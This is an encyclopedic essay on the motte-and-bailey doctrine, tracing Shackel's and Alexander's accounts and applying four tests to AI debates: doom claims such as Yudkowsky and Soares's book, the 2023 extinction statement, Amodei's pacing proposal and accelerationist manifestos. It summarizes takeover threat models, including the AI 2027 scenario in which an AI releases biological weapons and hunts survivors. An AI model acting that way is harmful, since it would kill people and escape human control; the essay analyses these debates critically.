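# The motte-and-bailey doctrine in disputes over AI safety and AI ethics

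## What the motte-and-bailey doctrine is and what a charge must show

A motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims whose holders protect it from criticism by switching between two positions. The bailey is a bold claim that they want to be true but cannot easily defend. The motte is a modest claim that almost anyone would grant. When critics attack the bailey, the holders defend the motte, then return to the bailey once the critics have gone. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel devised the term in the early 2000s to describe a habit of postmodernist writers. The blogger Scott Alexander popularized it in 2014, and people on every side of the argument about artificial intelligence now accuse one another of it. The charge is easy to make but hard to prove, because it concerns what people say over time and under pressure, which a single quotation cannot show.

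### The castle and the cycle

The name comes from a type of medieval castle. A stone tower stood on a mound, the motte, surrounded by good land, the bailey, which was enclosed by a ditch or other barrier. People valued the land and stayed in the dark, damp tower only when they had to. The ditch was enough to stop a few raiders, because defenders could pick them off as they struggled across. It was useless against a larger force, so the defenders retreated to the tower until the attackers left, then returned to the land.

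The argument works the same way. Someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a weaker one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim afterwards. Scott Alexander (2014), in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, gives the example of a religious group whose members talk as if God were a supernatural creator who parts seas and heals the sick. When atheists object that there may be no such being, the members reply that God is just another name for the beauty and order in the universe, which surely nobody denies. Once the atheists leave, the members go back to talking about a God who parts seas, without having defended the claim that such a creator exists.

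### Shackel's museum of manoeuvres

Shackel presented an early version of the idea in "Two Rhetorical Manoeuvres", a paper given at a conference on argumentation at the University of Windsor, Ontario, in May 2003. The full statement appeared in the journal *Metaphilosophy* as "The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology" (Shackel 2005), which named five devices that postmodernists supposedly use to win converts. The article is openly a polemic, and Shackel describes it as a small museum of other people's tricks, each with a label. Its targets included Michel Foucault, Jean-François Lyotard, Richard Rorty and the "strong programme" in the sociology of knowledge, which explains true and false beliefs by the same kinds of social cause.

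The simplest case is the Troll's truism, a single ambiguous sentence that is trivial on one reading and exciting but false on the other. Shackel's later example is "morality is socially constructed". Most listeners take this to mean a radical relativism about right and wrong. A speaker who meets resistance can say that "morality" means only our beliefs about right and wrong, which we pick up from the people around us. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such sentences "deepities". A motte-and-bailey doctrine has the same structure on a larger scale, with a core of dull, defensible claims surrounded by exciting ones.

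Shackel's main worked example is Foucault on truth. In the interview "Truth and Power", Foucault says that truth is already power, that each society has its own "regime of truth", and that the political question is "truth itself". These claims are exciting if "truth" has its ordinary meaning. But Foucault also defines truth as a system of ordered procedures for producing, regulating and circulating statements. Shackel replaces each "truth" in the passage with this definition. The passage then describes how institutions produce and distribute statements, which few people would dispute.

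A defender could answer that Foucault is proposing a theory of truth, not merely redefining a word. Shackel replies with a short proof that the theory would be false. The proof uses a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that any adequate account of truth must yield every sentence of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white".

1. Suppose that a statement is true if and only if a society has manufactured the belief in it. This is Foucault's view, read as a theory.
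2. By Tarski's condition, "The sun revolves around the earth" is true if and only if the sun revolves around the earth.
3. Two thousand years ago, "The sun revolves around the earth" was a belief of the socially manufactured kind.
4. So, by the theory, the statement was true at that time, and by Tarski's condition the sun then revolved around the earth.

The conclusion is absurd, so one of the premises must be false. A follower of Foucault would most likely reject Tarski's condition because it seems to assume that truth is correspondence with reality. Shackel answers that the condition only describes how people use the word "true", and that even very thin theories of truth satisfy it. Foucault's view is therefore false as a theory and mundane as a definition, and it appeals to readers because they take it both ways at once. In one paragraph of Foucault's, Shackel counts fourteen uses of "truth",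 "true" or a related phrase, and finds eight in the special sense, three in the ordinary sense and three in both.

This is good evidence of ambiguity but weaker evidence of retreat. Shackel writes that Foucault "can" withdraw to the definition when pressed and "can" come out again afterwards, but the article records no occasion on which Foucault did so in response to a critic. The definition also appears in the same text as the bold sentences, and Foucault even warns that by truth he does not mean the truths that people discover and accept. Shackel attributes this candour to poor craftsmanship. Foucault's defenders have reasonably said that a writer who announces a special sense should be read in that sense. Shackel later replied that Foucault's choice of the word makes no sense on this reading. He argued that Foucault wanted readers to think they were getting a theory of truth and included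 the definition as an escape.

Shackel's other case from 2005 is a real exchange between the physicist Alan Sokal and the literary theorist Stanley Fish. In 1996 Sokal published a hoax article full of postmodernist doctrine, including the denial that there is a world whose properties are independent of human beings. Fish answered that sociologists of science of course accept that the world is real and independent of our observations, and that what people construct is the vocabulary in which they describe it. Shackel calls this a beautiful example of the retreat to a trivial truth. But the bold claim comes from Sokal's parody. Fish was retreating if Sokal stated the doctrine fairly and correcting the record if Sokal exaggerated it, and the two look identical from the outside.

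### A doctrine and the fallacies it permits

By 2014 bloggers were applying the term to ethics, politics and religion, and many of them called it a "motte-and-bailey fallacy" or strategic equivocation. On the University of Oxford's *Practical Ethics* blog that September, Shackel objected to both descriptions. A fallacy is an invalid argument, but a doctrine is a body of propositions and so isn't an argument at all. Equivocation is giving one term different meanings where the meaning should stay fixed. Troll's truisms do rely on a word with two senses, but a speaker can also move from the bailey to the motte by ceasing to assert one proposition and asserting another.

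The doctrine makes fallacies available. The basic one is to offer arguments for the motte as if they supported the bailey. Shackel gives its crudest form as "Motte, therefore Bailey" and says there is no shortage of people who argue like this.

The distinction between a fallacy and a doctrine determines who can be guilty. Some people had defended groups against the charge by pointing out that different members made the bold claim and the modest one. Shackel concedes that this defence would work against a charge of fallacy, because a fallacy needs a single argument and things that different people say do not add up to one. But a doctrine can have many adherents. If several people declare their allegiance to it, and some advance the bailey under cover that others provide by defending the motte, critics can fairly complain about the arrangement as a whole. The charge therefore requires a doctrine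 that both sets of people profess, and Shackel says little about how to establish that.

Shackel also claims, in 2005 and again in 2014, that the diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a doctrine, since anyone who knows the doctrine will see that it needed "systematic vacillation" to survive. *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016), a post on a philosophy blog, disputes this. It argues that how defensible a position is depends on who is defending it, since one person may know how to defend the bolder claims while another with the same beliefs can only fall back on the obvious ones. It adds that philosophical positions normally have a secure core surrounded by guesses and suggestions, because that is how people explore a subject, and that the fault lies in what someone does with this structure in an actual exchange. This seems right, and it means that an accuser cannot convict a doctrine by sorting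 its contents into strong and weak claims, and must show that someone moved between them.

### Alexander's version and the weak man

Most people who use the term today learned it from Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, where he tried to state it clearly in a November 2014 post. In his version, a speaker makes a controversial statement and, when challenged, retreats to an uncontroversial one and says that this "was what you meant all along", so that the challenger looks silly. When the argument is over, the speaker returns to the controversial statement. Alexander makes the false claim about what the speaker meant more explicit than Shackel does, and this is probably his most useful addition. His six examples include feminism, quack medicine, the "rationalist" community to which he belongs, and predictions of a technological singularity.

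Alexander also contrasts the doctrine with the weak man. Unlike a straw man, which is an invented opponent, a weak man is a real opponent who does not represent the side under attack, as when someone argues against religion in general by citing the few believers who want to kill gay people. A critic who attacks a weak man replaces a strong position with a weak one that is easier to attack, while a defender who retreats to a motte replaces a weak position with a strong one that is easier to defend. Alexander credits this comparison, with some doubt, to his friend Robby Bensinger.

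The same exchange can look like a motte-and-bailey or an attack on a weak man. Suppose one person defends feminism by saying that women are people, and another attacks it by denying that all men are terrible. The defender can complain of a weak man and the attacker can complain of a motte, but neither complaint settles what feminism is. Alexander thinks that question is not worth asking. In his view, the doctrine gets its strength from the way people argue about "vague clouds of ideas", and he recommends arguing about specific propositions instead. Saying that a remedy gives patients hope plainly changes the subject if the question is whether it cures cancer, but passes for an answer if the question is whether it is "okay". Alexander says that if it is even slightly hard to tell who is using a motte and who is attacking a weak man, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier.

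That advice is sound for two people talking, but less useful for anyone who has to deal with movements. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, a post from the same rationalist circle, points out that people often have to defend a group because others will judge them by its reputation.

### Harris's objection

The first serious objection is as old as the idea. At the Windsor conference, the rhetoric scholar Randy Allen Harris complained in *Commentary on Shackel* (2003) that the concept invites its users to break the principle of charity, the rule that one should answer an opponent's position in its most reasonable form. Harris compared an accuser who learns only enough about a position to attack it, and then announces that its holders are hiding in a tower, to someone inside a siege engine, who is as guilty of avoiding the real fight on the bailey as the person in the tower. Harris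 wanted critics to explore the disagreement with more care and respect.

Shackel's later work answers part of Harris's objection. The 2005 article treats Foucault's bold claim as a theory and tries to refute it with an argument from Tarski, which is more than most later accusers have done. Requiring systematic vacillation also sets a standard of proof, at least in principle. But the article also contains clear examples of what Harris objects to. Shackel introduces the five labels as additions to "a vocabulary of dismissal", a substitute for refuting the same errors again. Shackel also extends the diagnosis from a few authors to postmodernism as a whole, then says that there is no time to defend so large a claim.

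Shackel made a more worrying remark under the 2014 post, in reply to a reader who suggested that opponents of postmodernism also exploit ambiguity. He said that one way of retreating to the motte is to complain that a critic has attributed something absurd to you. The complaint is sometimes such a retreat, but people whose views a critic has misdescribed will make the same complaint. If complaining counts as further evidence of guilt, they have no way to clear themselves.

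*Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes the charge from the point of view of the accused. A critic says that the rationalist community bases all thinking on explicit calculation. A member produces articles in which rationalists also recommend emotion and intuition, and the critic answers that those articles are just the motte. Suppose that some people in a group always make a sensible claim, some always make a crazy one, and others make the crazy claim and retreat to the sensible one. If someone who has only made the sensible claim protests, the critic will point to the people who retreat, and will be right about them. The post grants that groups do sometimes divide these roles on purpose, and gives the example of the youth wings of Finnish political parties, which often say more radical things than the parties themselves. It advises being very cautious with the charge, because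 an accuser who treats every denial as a motte may never change their mind.

An accuser can also misidentify the bailey. *Mottes Baileys Strawmen and Cherry* (2021) describes critics who attack a position they have invented, or a fringe view they pass off as influential. Hardly anybody holds the position, so nobody defends it, and the critics mistake the silence for a retreat.

### Four tests for a charge

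Together, these sources imply four conditions that a sound charge must meet, though none sets them out as a list. They are summarized below.

1. The two claims differ, so that someone could accept the modest one and reject the bold one.
2. The accused asserts the bold claim, or professes a doctrine that includes it.
3. Under challenge, the accused or fellow adherents defend only the modest claim, and present it as all that they ever meant.
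4. Afterwards they use the bold claim again, without any new defence of it.

The requirement that the claims differ comes from Shackel's account of Troll's truisms. The requirement about assertion comes from the 2014 clarification and is supported by the warnings about invented and fringe baileys. Alexander adds the requirement of a pretence that the modest claim was the whole meaning. Every version requires a return to the bold claim, since without it there is no vacillation. In practice an accuser needs at least three dated statements: the bold claim, the modest claim in reply to a challenge, and the bold claim again. Many charges include only the first two, or otherwise lack one of the three, and the missing statement is usually the return.

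An open concession fails these tests. Suppose a seller says a remedy cures cancer, is shown contrary evidence, and answers, "I was wrong about that, but it does comfort people." The two claims differ, and the seller did assert the bold one. But the seller admits giving it up, so there is no pretence about what it meant, and there is no return if the seller stays with the modest claim. *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* likewise says the charge does not apply to someone who falls back to a safer position and stays there, or to someone who returns to the bold claim with the means to defend it. The second case matters in any field where the evidence changes quickly, because a claim that was indefensible one year may have good support the next.

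The charge also fails when the two claims come from different speakers who share no doctrine. *Mob and Bailey* (Screwtape, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, prints a conversation in which Amy questions the value of tautologies and Bob seems to swing between patient explanation and abuse. The post then reprints the conversation with the correct names, which show that the abuse came from a third person, Bella. Bob never asserts the bold claim, roughly that anyone who doubts tautologies is an idiot, while Bella asserts it throughout and never retreats. Both are consistent, and the vacillation exists only in Amy's impression of the pair. Screwtape suggests choosing one person, asking what that person believes and ignoring everyone else for the time being. This is difficult on social media, where a reader meets dozens of such speakers in a single stream.

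If Bob and Bella had both signed a manifesto that contained the bold claim, Shackel's point about adherents would apply and the charge could go ahead. A shared label is much weaker evidence than a manifesto. One reader of *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* proposed, as a check, asking the person with the modest view to say in the group's own channels that the bold claim is false. A refusal is suspicious, though people have other reasons to avoid quarrelling with their allies in public.

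A charge that passes all four tests does not show that the bold claim is false, only that its holders have been relying on a defence of a different claim. It also does not show that they meant to deceive. Shackel writes throughout of dishonesty, but *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* observes that people can honestly not know where the trivial part of their view ends and the doubtful part begins.

### The parties to the AI debate

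People who fear doom believe that advanced AI will, or probably will, destroy humanity. Accelerationists want the world to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. Their best-known movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", began online in 2022. People in AI ethics work mainly on harms that AI causes now, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. People in AI safety work on keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Many of them fear doom, and many others think it is unlikely but worth guarding against.

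## Charges against claims that AI will destroy humanity

### The singularity and general intelligence

An early charge against people who expected superhuman AI came from their own circle. Alexander's last example in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* is the "singularitarians", who predicted with certainty that there would be a technological singularity. When defending this prediction, they defined "singularity" as a time when technology is too different for anyone to imagine, and few people would deny that technology will probably get strange. The rest of the time, they meant an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems until they far surpass humans. Alexander thought this was far less certain and needed much more evidence.

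The example is a Troll's truism because the same word can express both claims. Alexander names no singularitarian and cites no exchange, so he explains how such a retreat would work without showing that anyone has made it.

By 2026, Alexander was himself arguing for something close to the bailey. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), he tells Pinker, a psychologist who doubts predictions of doom, that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point pass human intelligence. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no compelling argument that it will do so just below the human level.

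AI companies now also discuss an intelligence explosion, which would go further than AI surpassing people. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. By the end of November he was proposing a speed limit to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", which is roughly another name for an intelligence explosion.

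Early debates about the intelligence explosion often imagined a single program improving itself in a basement. Gyges points out in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that current AI needs far too much electricity and computing power for that, and that perhaps five companies do frontier research. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion today therefore has better support for one inside a large company than for one in a basement. Someone who makes that prediction now and argues for it from the record is defending the bailey, though this does not excuse a speaker who used the vague definition to avoid criticism in 2014.

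The blogger Venkatesh Rao used the castle metaphor more loosely in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), which attacked the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do whatever a human mind can. Rao called it a leap of faith that "a series of mottes will converge to a bailey". The mottes are presumably working systems that each do a particular task, and the bailey is a general mind. Rao compared this to believing that ever better airplanes will eventually turn into a time machine, and complained that believers in AGI accused doubters of moving the goalposts.

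Rao's airplane comparison objects to an extrapolation and doesn't describe anyone retreating to a more defensible claim. The objection was more reasonable in June 2021 than it is now. Alexander recalls that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. GPT-4 could, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The models that are best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training in those skills.

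Rao's other objection, that AGI is not "a well-posed concept", has held up better. A computer can be universal in an exact sense because mathematicians have defined what is computable, but nobody has an equivalent definition for intelligence. Pinker likewise holds that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can know only what it learns from observation and experiment. Test scores cannot settle whether AGI is a well-posed concept. Doom claims do not depend on the answer, however, because an AI that was much better than people at enough things could be dangerous whether or not it was "general".

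### Near-certainty and a risk worth reducing

The most important charge against doom claims today concerns probability. The bailey would be that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and the motte would be that the risk is not negligible. One well-known text comes close to stating the bailey, and another comes close to stating the motte.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They mean the title literally. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, summarizes their thesis as the claim that life on Earth will end if the big AI companies succeed in building AI that is smarter than humans at everything. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider this outcome predictable rather than speculative, and think the only rational response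 is an immediate global halt to large-scale AI development.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is a single sentence. It calls for reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026) to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 2% and people who put it at 99% could both sign it.

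The two claims differ, and some people profess both. Yudkowsky and Soares signed the statement, but they write in the book's introduction that they considered it a severe understatement. To commit a motte-and-bailey, they would have to say that it was all they ever meant. Yudkowsky has put the odds of catastrophe at 99.5%, and Soares has put them above 95%. Soares also objects to the word "risk" because it suggests too much doubt.

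The record over time also suggests that Yudkowsky and his co-author have not retreated from their bold claim, though it may be wrong. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". His post called it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Given the date, he could have dismissed the post as a joke. Instead, he co-wrote a book that argues in earnest for much the same conclusion.

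Other people who worry about AI never made the bold claim. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) attributes it to both the book and "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, saying that both assert that superintelligent AI "will almost certainly destroy or render humanity obsolete within the next decade". The book's title states a condition but gives no date. The description fits "AI 2027" even less well, at least for one of its authors. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) notes that Alexander co-wrote the scenario and puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. A critic who took "almost certainly" as Alexander's bailey and "one in five" as his motte would be accusing him of abandoning a position he did not hold.

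AI 2027 is partly to blame for such readings. In one of its two endings, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Readers can easily mistake such a detailed story for a confident prediction, even though AI 2027 gives 2027 only as the most likely year and includes somewhat later medians.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, attacks the bold claims directly. He grants that the dangers of AI are real but calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. Alexander offers his point about successive GPT models in reply to one of Pinker's four arguments, the one about the nature of intelligence, and does not say that it proves the rest. Otherwise the point might look like a motte, since "the next model will be better" is a much weaker claim than "one in five".

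It is hard to charge the whole movement with using the signatories of 2023 as cover for the book. Such a charge needs a doctrine that the group's members share, and signing one sentence about priorities does not commit anyone to the book. Even hostile critics concede the difficulty. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community", and choose the book as the nearest thing to one. Some readers do connect the statement with the book. The reviewer in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* looked forward to the book because of the statement, expected it to explain why experts were so concerned, and was disappointed.

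The closest match to the suspected retreat comes from Kendiukhov (2025), who defends the book. *The statement "IABIED" is true* separates three claims: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true, and that governments should shut AI development down. Kendiukhov says the title would still be true even if more than 95% of the specific arguments were wrong, because humanity would have to solve many hard and unrelated problems at once and in a hurry. He also says that, given astronomical stakes, a non-negligible chance of doom is enough to justify shutting down AI, even if that chance is below 99%.

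The bailey and the motte appear here within a few lines of each other. Still, Kendiukhov uses the modest claim to support the policy and continues to assert that the title is true. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger's review of the book, similarly separates the book's thesis, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, from the question of how confident readers should be. This drops a specific probability but keeps the bold thesis.

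A better criticism of Kendiukhov is that a claim is very hard to test if it can survive the loss of 95% of its arguments. Gyges makes this complaint about belief in inevitable doom generally. Gyges thinks believers should have changed their minds when, for instance, it proved relatively easy to convey human values to a language model. Since they did not, Gyges concludes that "the goalposts will always move". Gyges does not use Shackel's term, and the complaint is nearly the reverse of a motte-and-bailey charge, because it accuses people of staying in the bailey whatever happens.

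### From extinction to disempowerment

*Levels of Doom*, a LessWrong post from about mid-2025, uses the term "motte-and-bailey" for a retreat to a milder outcome rather than to a lower probability. Someone who fears extinction (the bailey) may present the argument as one about existential risk, which includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control to AI (the motte). The speaker may do this innocently, assuming that everybody would hate to lose control. But many people would not, and some expect humanity to be disempowered and think life would be about as good as in any other likely future. The post concludes that warnings about extinction should not be recast as warnings about existential risk.

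The same post also defends Yudkowsky, who talks about extinction because he expects it. Many of his arguments would still suggest that disempowerment or worse is nearly inevitable even if AI systems cared about people just enough to keep them alive. A critic who refutes only the part about extinction has therefore not answered those arguments.

The difference between extinction and disempowerment affects how people should quote surveys. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) keeps the question's wording when it cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Anyone who shortened this to "a 10% chance of extinction" would be using evidence for the broader claim (the motte) to support the claim about extinction alone (the bailey).

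### What a halt has to assume

Whether the modest claim is enough depends on which measures its holder wants to take. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe with probability p would cause a loss of 100 units, and that a measure would halve that probability. The measure then prevents an expected loss of 50p units and is worth taking if it costs less than that. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the threshold rises to 500p.

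| Measure | Cost of measure | Cost of catastrophe | Worth at p = 5% | Worth taking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of AI companies | 1 | 100 | 2.5 | 2% |
| Halt to AI development | 20 | 100 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Halt to AI development | 20 | 1,000 | 25 | 4% |

A person who will defend only a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity can consistently ask for audits. If the same person demands a halt to AI development and values the loss of humanity at 100 units, the demand relies on the bailey, because a 5% chance is far too low to justify it. If the person values the loss at 1,000 units, a 5% chance justifies the halt, and the demand doesn't rely on the bailey.

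Kendiukhov's appeal to astronomical stakes takes this second route, which is legitimate but shifts the dispute to the other numbers. Gyges quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply to the book: one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence, since people already die of age and illness and superintelligence might change that. On this view, a halt does much more than 20 units of harm. If it did 200, it would again be justified only if the probability of catastrophe were above 40%, even with the catastrophe at 1,000. The assumption that a halt would halve the risk is also disputable. If a halt removed the risk entirely, the threshold in the table's second row would fall from 40% to 20%. Another writer whom Gyges quotes thinks that pauses would probably set back progress towards safe AI, in which case a halt might be worth nothing at any probability of catastrophe.

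An accuser therefore cannot infer a hidden belief in near-certain doom from support for a halt alone. The estimate p may also be meaningless. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) reports that Pinker dismissed Alexander's estimate, which Robbins gives as 25 to 30%, as "moods with decimal points". If Pinker is right, nobody can do this calculation, including people who reject a halt because the risk is small. Robbins adds that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Their quarrel over the bold claim has not led them to different policies, at least at that level of detail.

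### The dispute over slowing down

Support for a halt became a practical question in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei called for improving AI models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In a second essay, on November 30, he announced an experiment in which Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

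Some critics openly called for a stronger remedy than Amodei's. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown with China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, while Amodei seems to think that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course is to stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Both critics object to the size of the remedy rather than charging Amodei with a motte-and-bailey, and he gives little opening for that charge because he states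 the danger and the limits of his proposal together.

Other critics questioned the companies' motives. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that slowing "the frontier" works as a barrier against business rivals. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suggested that talk of doom helps established companies obtain regulations that they can afford and newcomers cannot. Alexander replied that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This dispute is about sincerity, which is a separate question from whether anyone retreats to a weaker claim when challenged, since both sincere believers and companies exaggerating for profit could do so or not.

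The remarks that set off part of this dispute come closer to a bailey and a motte. LaBossiere quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, as saying that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". Coxon also said that people building these systems believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Trent, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years. "A strong chance" sounds like more than 10%, although most people would use the phrase for a 10% chance that their plane will crash. Hubinger was also giving his own view, not explaining what Coxon had meant. To accuse either of them of using the motte-and-bailey doctrine, a critic would have to show that he reduced "a strong chance" to 10% when challenged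 and then returned to the stronger wording.

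## Charges against accelerationists, and Zvi Mowshowitz's uses of the term

Critics accuse accelerationists of defending technology in general whenever someone attacks their plans for AI. The motte is that technological progress has been good for people. The bailey is that companies should build AI without restraint, even if it replaces humanity. Some people want AI built without restraint because they expect it to serve humans, and others because they don't mind if it replaces humanity. A critic who accuses a particular person of holding the whole bailey therefore has to show that the person accepts the replacement of humanity as well as unrestrained development.

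### Two manifestos

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the start of e/acc to May 2022. That July its founder, writing as Beff Jezos, and a co-author called bayeslord set out its principles in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argue from physics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. Living things are good at this, and intelligence makes them better. They count capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because competition moves resources to whatever helps civilization grow. They say regulators' models are too simple to control such a complex system, so regulators should let markets find the uses of a new technology. E/acc aims to follow and speed up this "will of the universe".

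The manifesto says little about whether technology has been good for people. It measures progress by how much energy and intelligence a civilization commands, and declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds need not be biological. It argues that the "light of consciousness/intelligence" must move to other materials to reach the stars, and that trying to keep humanity as it is now risks "catastrophic failure". This comes close to the bailey, but the manifesto never says that companies should build AI even if it kills everyone. It also applies the label "post-humanists" only to "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)", and so records a disagreement within the movement on this point.

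One reader objected to inferring what people ought to do from what the universe tends to do. The reader imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that is no reason to let the woman die.

The modest claim is much easier to find in the work of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he says that growth leads to "higher well being" and credits technology with ending starvation through the Green Revolution and fighting pandemics with vaccines. He also rejects restraint on AI, writing that any slowdown "will cost lives" and calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He lists "existential risk" among the names for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life.

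On replacement, however, Andreessen's stated views contradict the charge. He believes that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation "works for us", that people will always be the masters of technology, and that the planet could hold 50 billion people or more. He takes the phrase from the English philosopher Nick Land but disagrees with him about the machine's effect on people. Land wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". As Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) explains, Land thinks that capitalism is already an artificial intelligence beyond anyone's control, and that humans are its temporary host.

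Andreessen's list of "patron saints" of techno-optimism is poor evidence that he accepts human extinction, though a critic could answer by pointing out that it includes Land, Jezos and bayeslord. The list has more than fifty names, among them Andy Warhol, Bertrand Russell and John Galt, the hero of a novel by Ayn Rand, and nobody could agree with all of them.

Two early reviews separated the manifesto's moderate claims from its extreme ones. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) found that most of its 5,221 words expressed faith in technology and a dislike of regulation, but that Andreessen "jumps the shark" near the end. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* said that anyone could agree with parts of it in a broad sense, but that its point was not in "its most general and defensible interpretation". That phrase nearly defines a motte, though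 the review does not use the word. Neither review describes Andreessen retreating from the extreme claims to the defensible ones. He published both together, under his own name, on his firm's website.

### From past technology to AI

Andreessen is more open to the accusation that he uses the motte as an argument for the bailey, which Shackel considered the basic fallacy. Vaccines and electric light have helped people, but this does not show that the next technology will, much less that nobody should regulate it. A reader of the newsletter Slow Boring traced this mistake to what Mowshowitz calls the "dial of progress", the idea that progress has a single dial and everyone must want it turned up or down. The reader said that people who argue this way generally know that one should judge technologies case by case, but think the public gains most if they simply shout for more progress. Mowshowitz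 grants that there is a lot of truth in this picture, because societies rarely get to choose both caution for dangerous research and speed for housing.

There is also a specific reason AI might break the pattern. The better-informed people Palladium consulted, both those who feared AI and those who welcomed extinction, said that humans benefited from earlier technology because they had a monopoly on intelligence. Artificial general intelligence would end that monopoly.

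Andreessen does reply in his manifesto, citing the economic principle of comparative advantage. Someone who is better than everyone at everything still gains by trading, because time spent on one task is time lost from another. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or check 100 contracts, and a person can write one report or check five contracts. For each contract checked, the AI gives up writing one report, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report. Both gain if the AI writes reports and gives the person half a report for each contract the person checks.

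Andreessen concludes that a free market "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". That is too strong a conclusion for the example, which depends on the AI's time being scarce. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for a dollar an hour, then checking a contract costs one cent, and the person can earn at most five cents an hour. Trade may continue, but nobody could live on that wage. An accelerationist who disputed those numbers would be defending the bailey directly.

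### Mowshowitz on Beff Jezos

Zvi Mowshowitz writes the AI newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and Nonzero's *The China Chip Rorschach Test* cites him as a good example of the AI safety community. In early December 2023 he published a post about Jezos, whom Forbes had just identified as Guillaume Verdon, founder of the start-up Extropic. Mowshowitz condemned Forbes for exposing Verdon, then attacked Verdon's views. His accusation describes a pattern close to Shackel's, but he doesn't use the term "motte-and-bailey".

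Mowshowitz complains that e/acc became so loud by "combining several exclusive positions into one label", some far more reasonable than others, and that they are united by hostility to the other side. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* distinguishes two of the possible positions. One is to build artificial general intelligence almost as fast as possible, on the assumption that making it safe will be easy. The other is to build it as fast as possible, knowing that humans will probably die, in the belief that it would be good for AI to replace them. Palladium described the same two camps among accelerationists as "naive optimists" and "honest extinctionists".

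The two positions are incompatible, because one predicts that people will flourish and the other that they will disappear. But if each camp sticks to its own position, nobody has retreated, as with Bob and Bella in the conversation about tautologies.

Mowshowitz does not accuse Jezos himself of retreating. On his account, Jezos openly holds the bailey position, advocating things that he expects would probably kill everyone and believing that this would be good. Mowshowitz credits him with owning his beliefs, and invites anyone who agrees to speak "directly into this microphone". Eliezer Yudkowsky likewise thought that he and Jezos had little to debate, since they seemed to agree about what would happen and disagree only about whether it was terrible.

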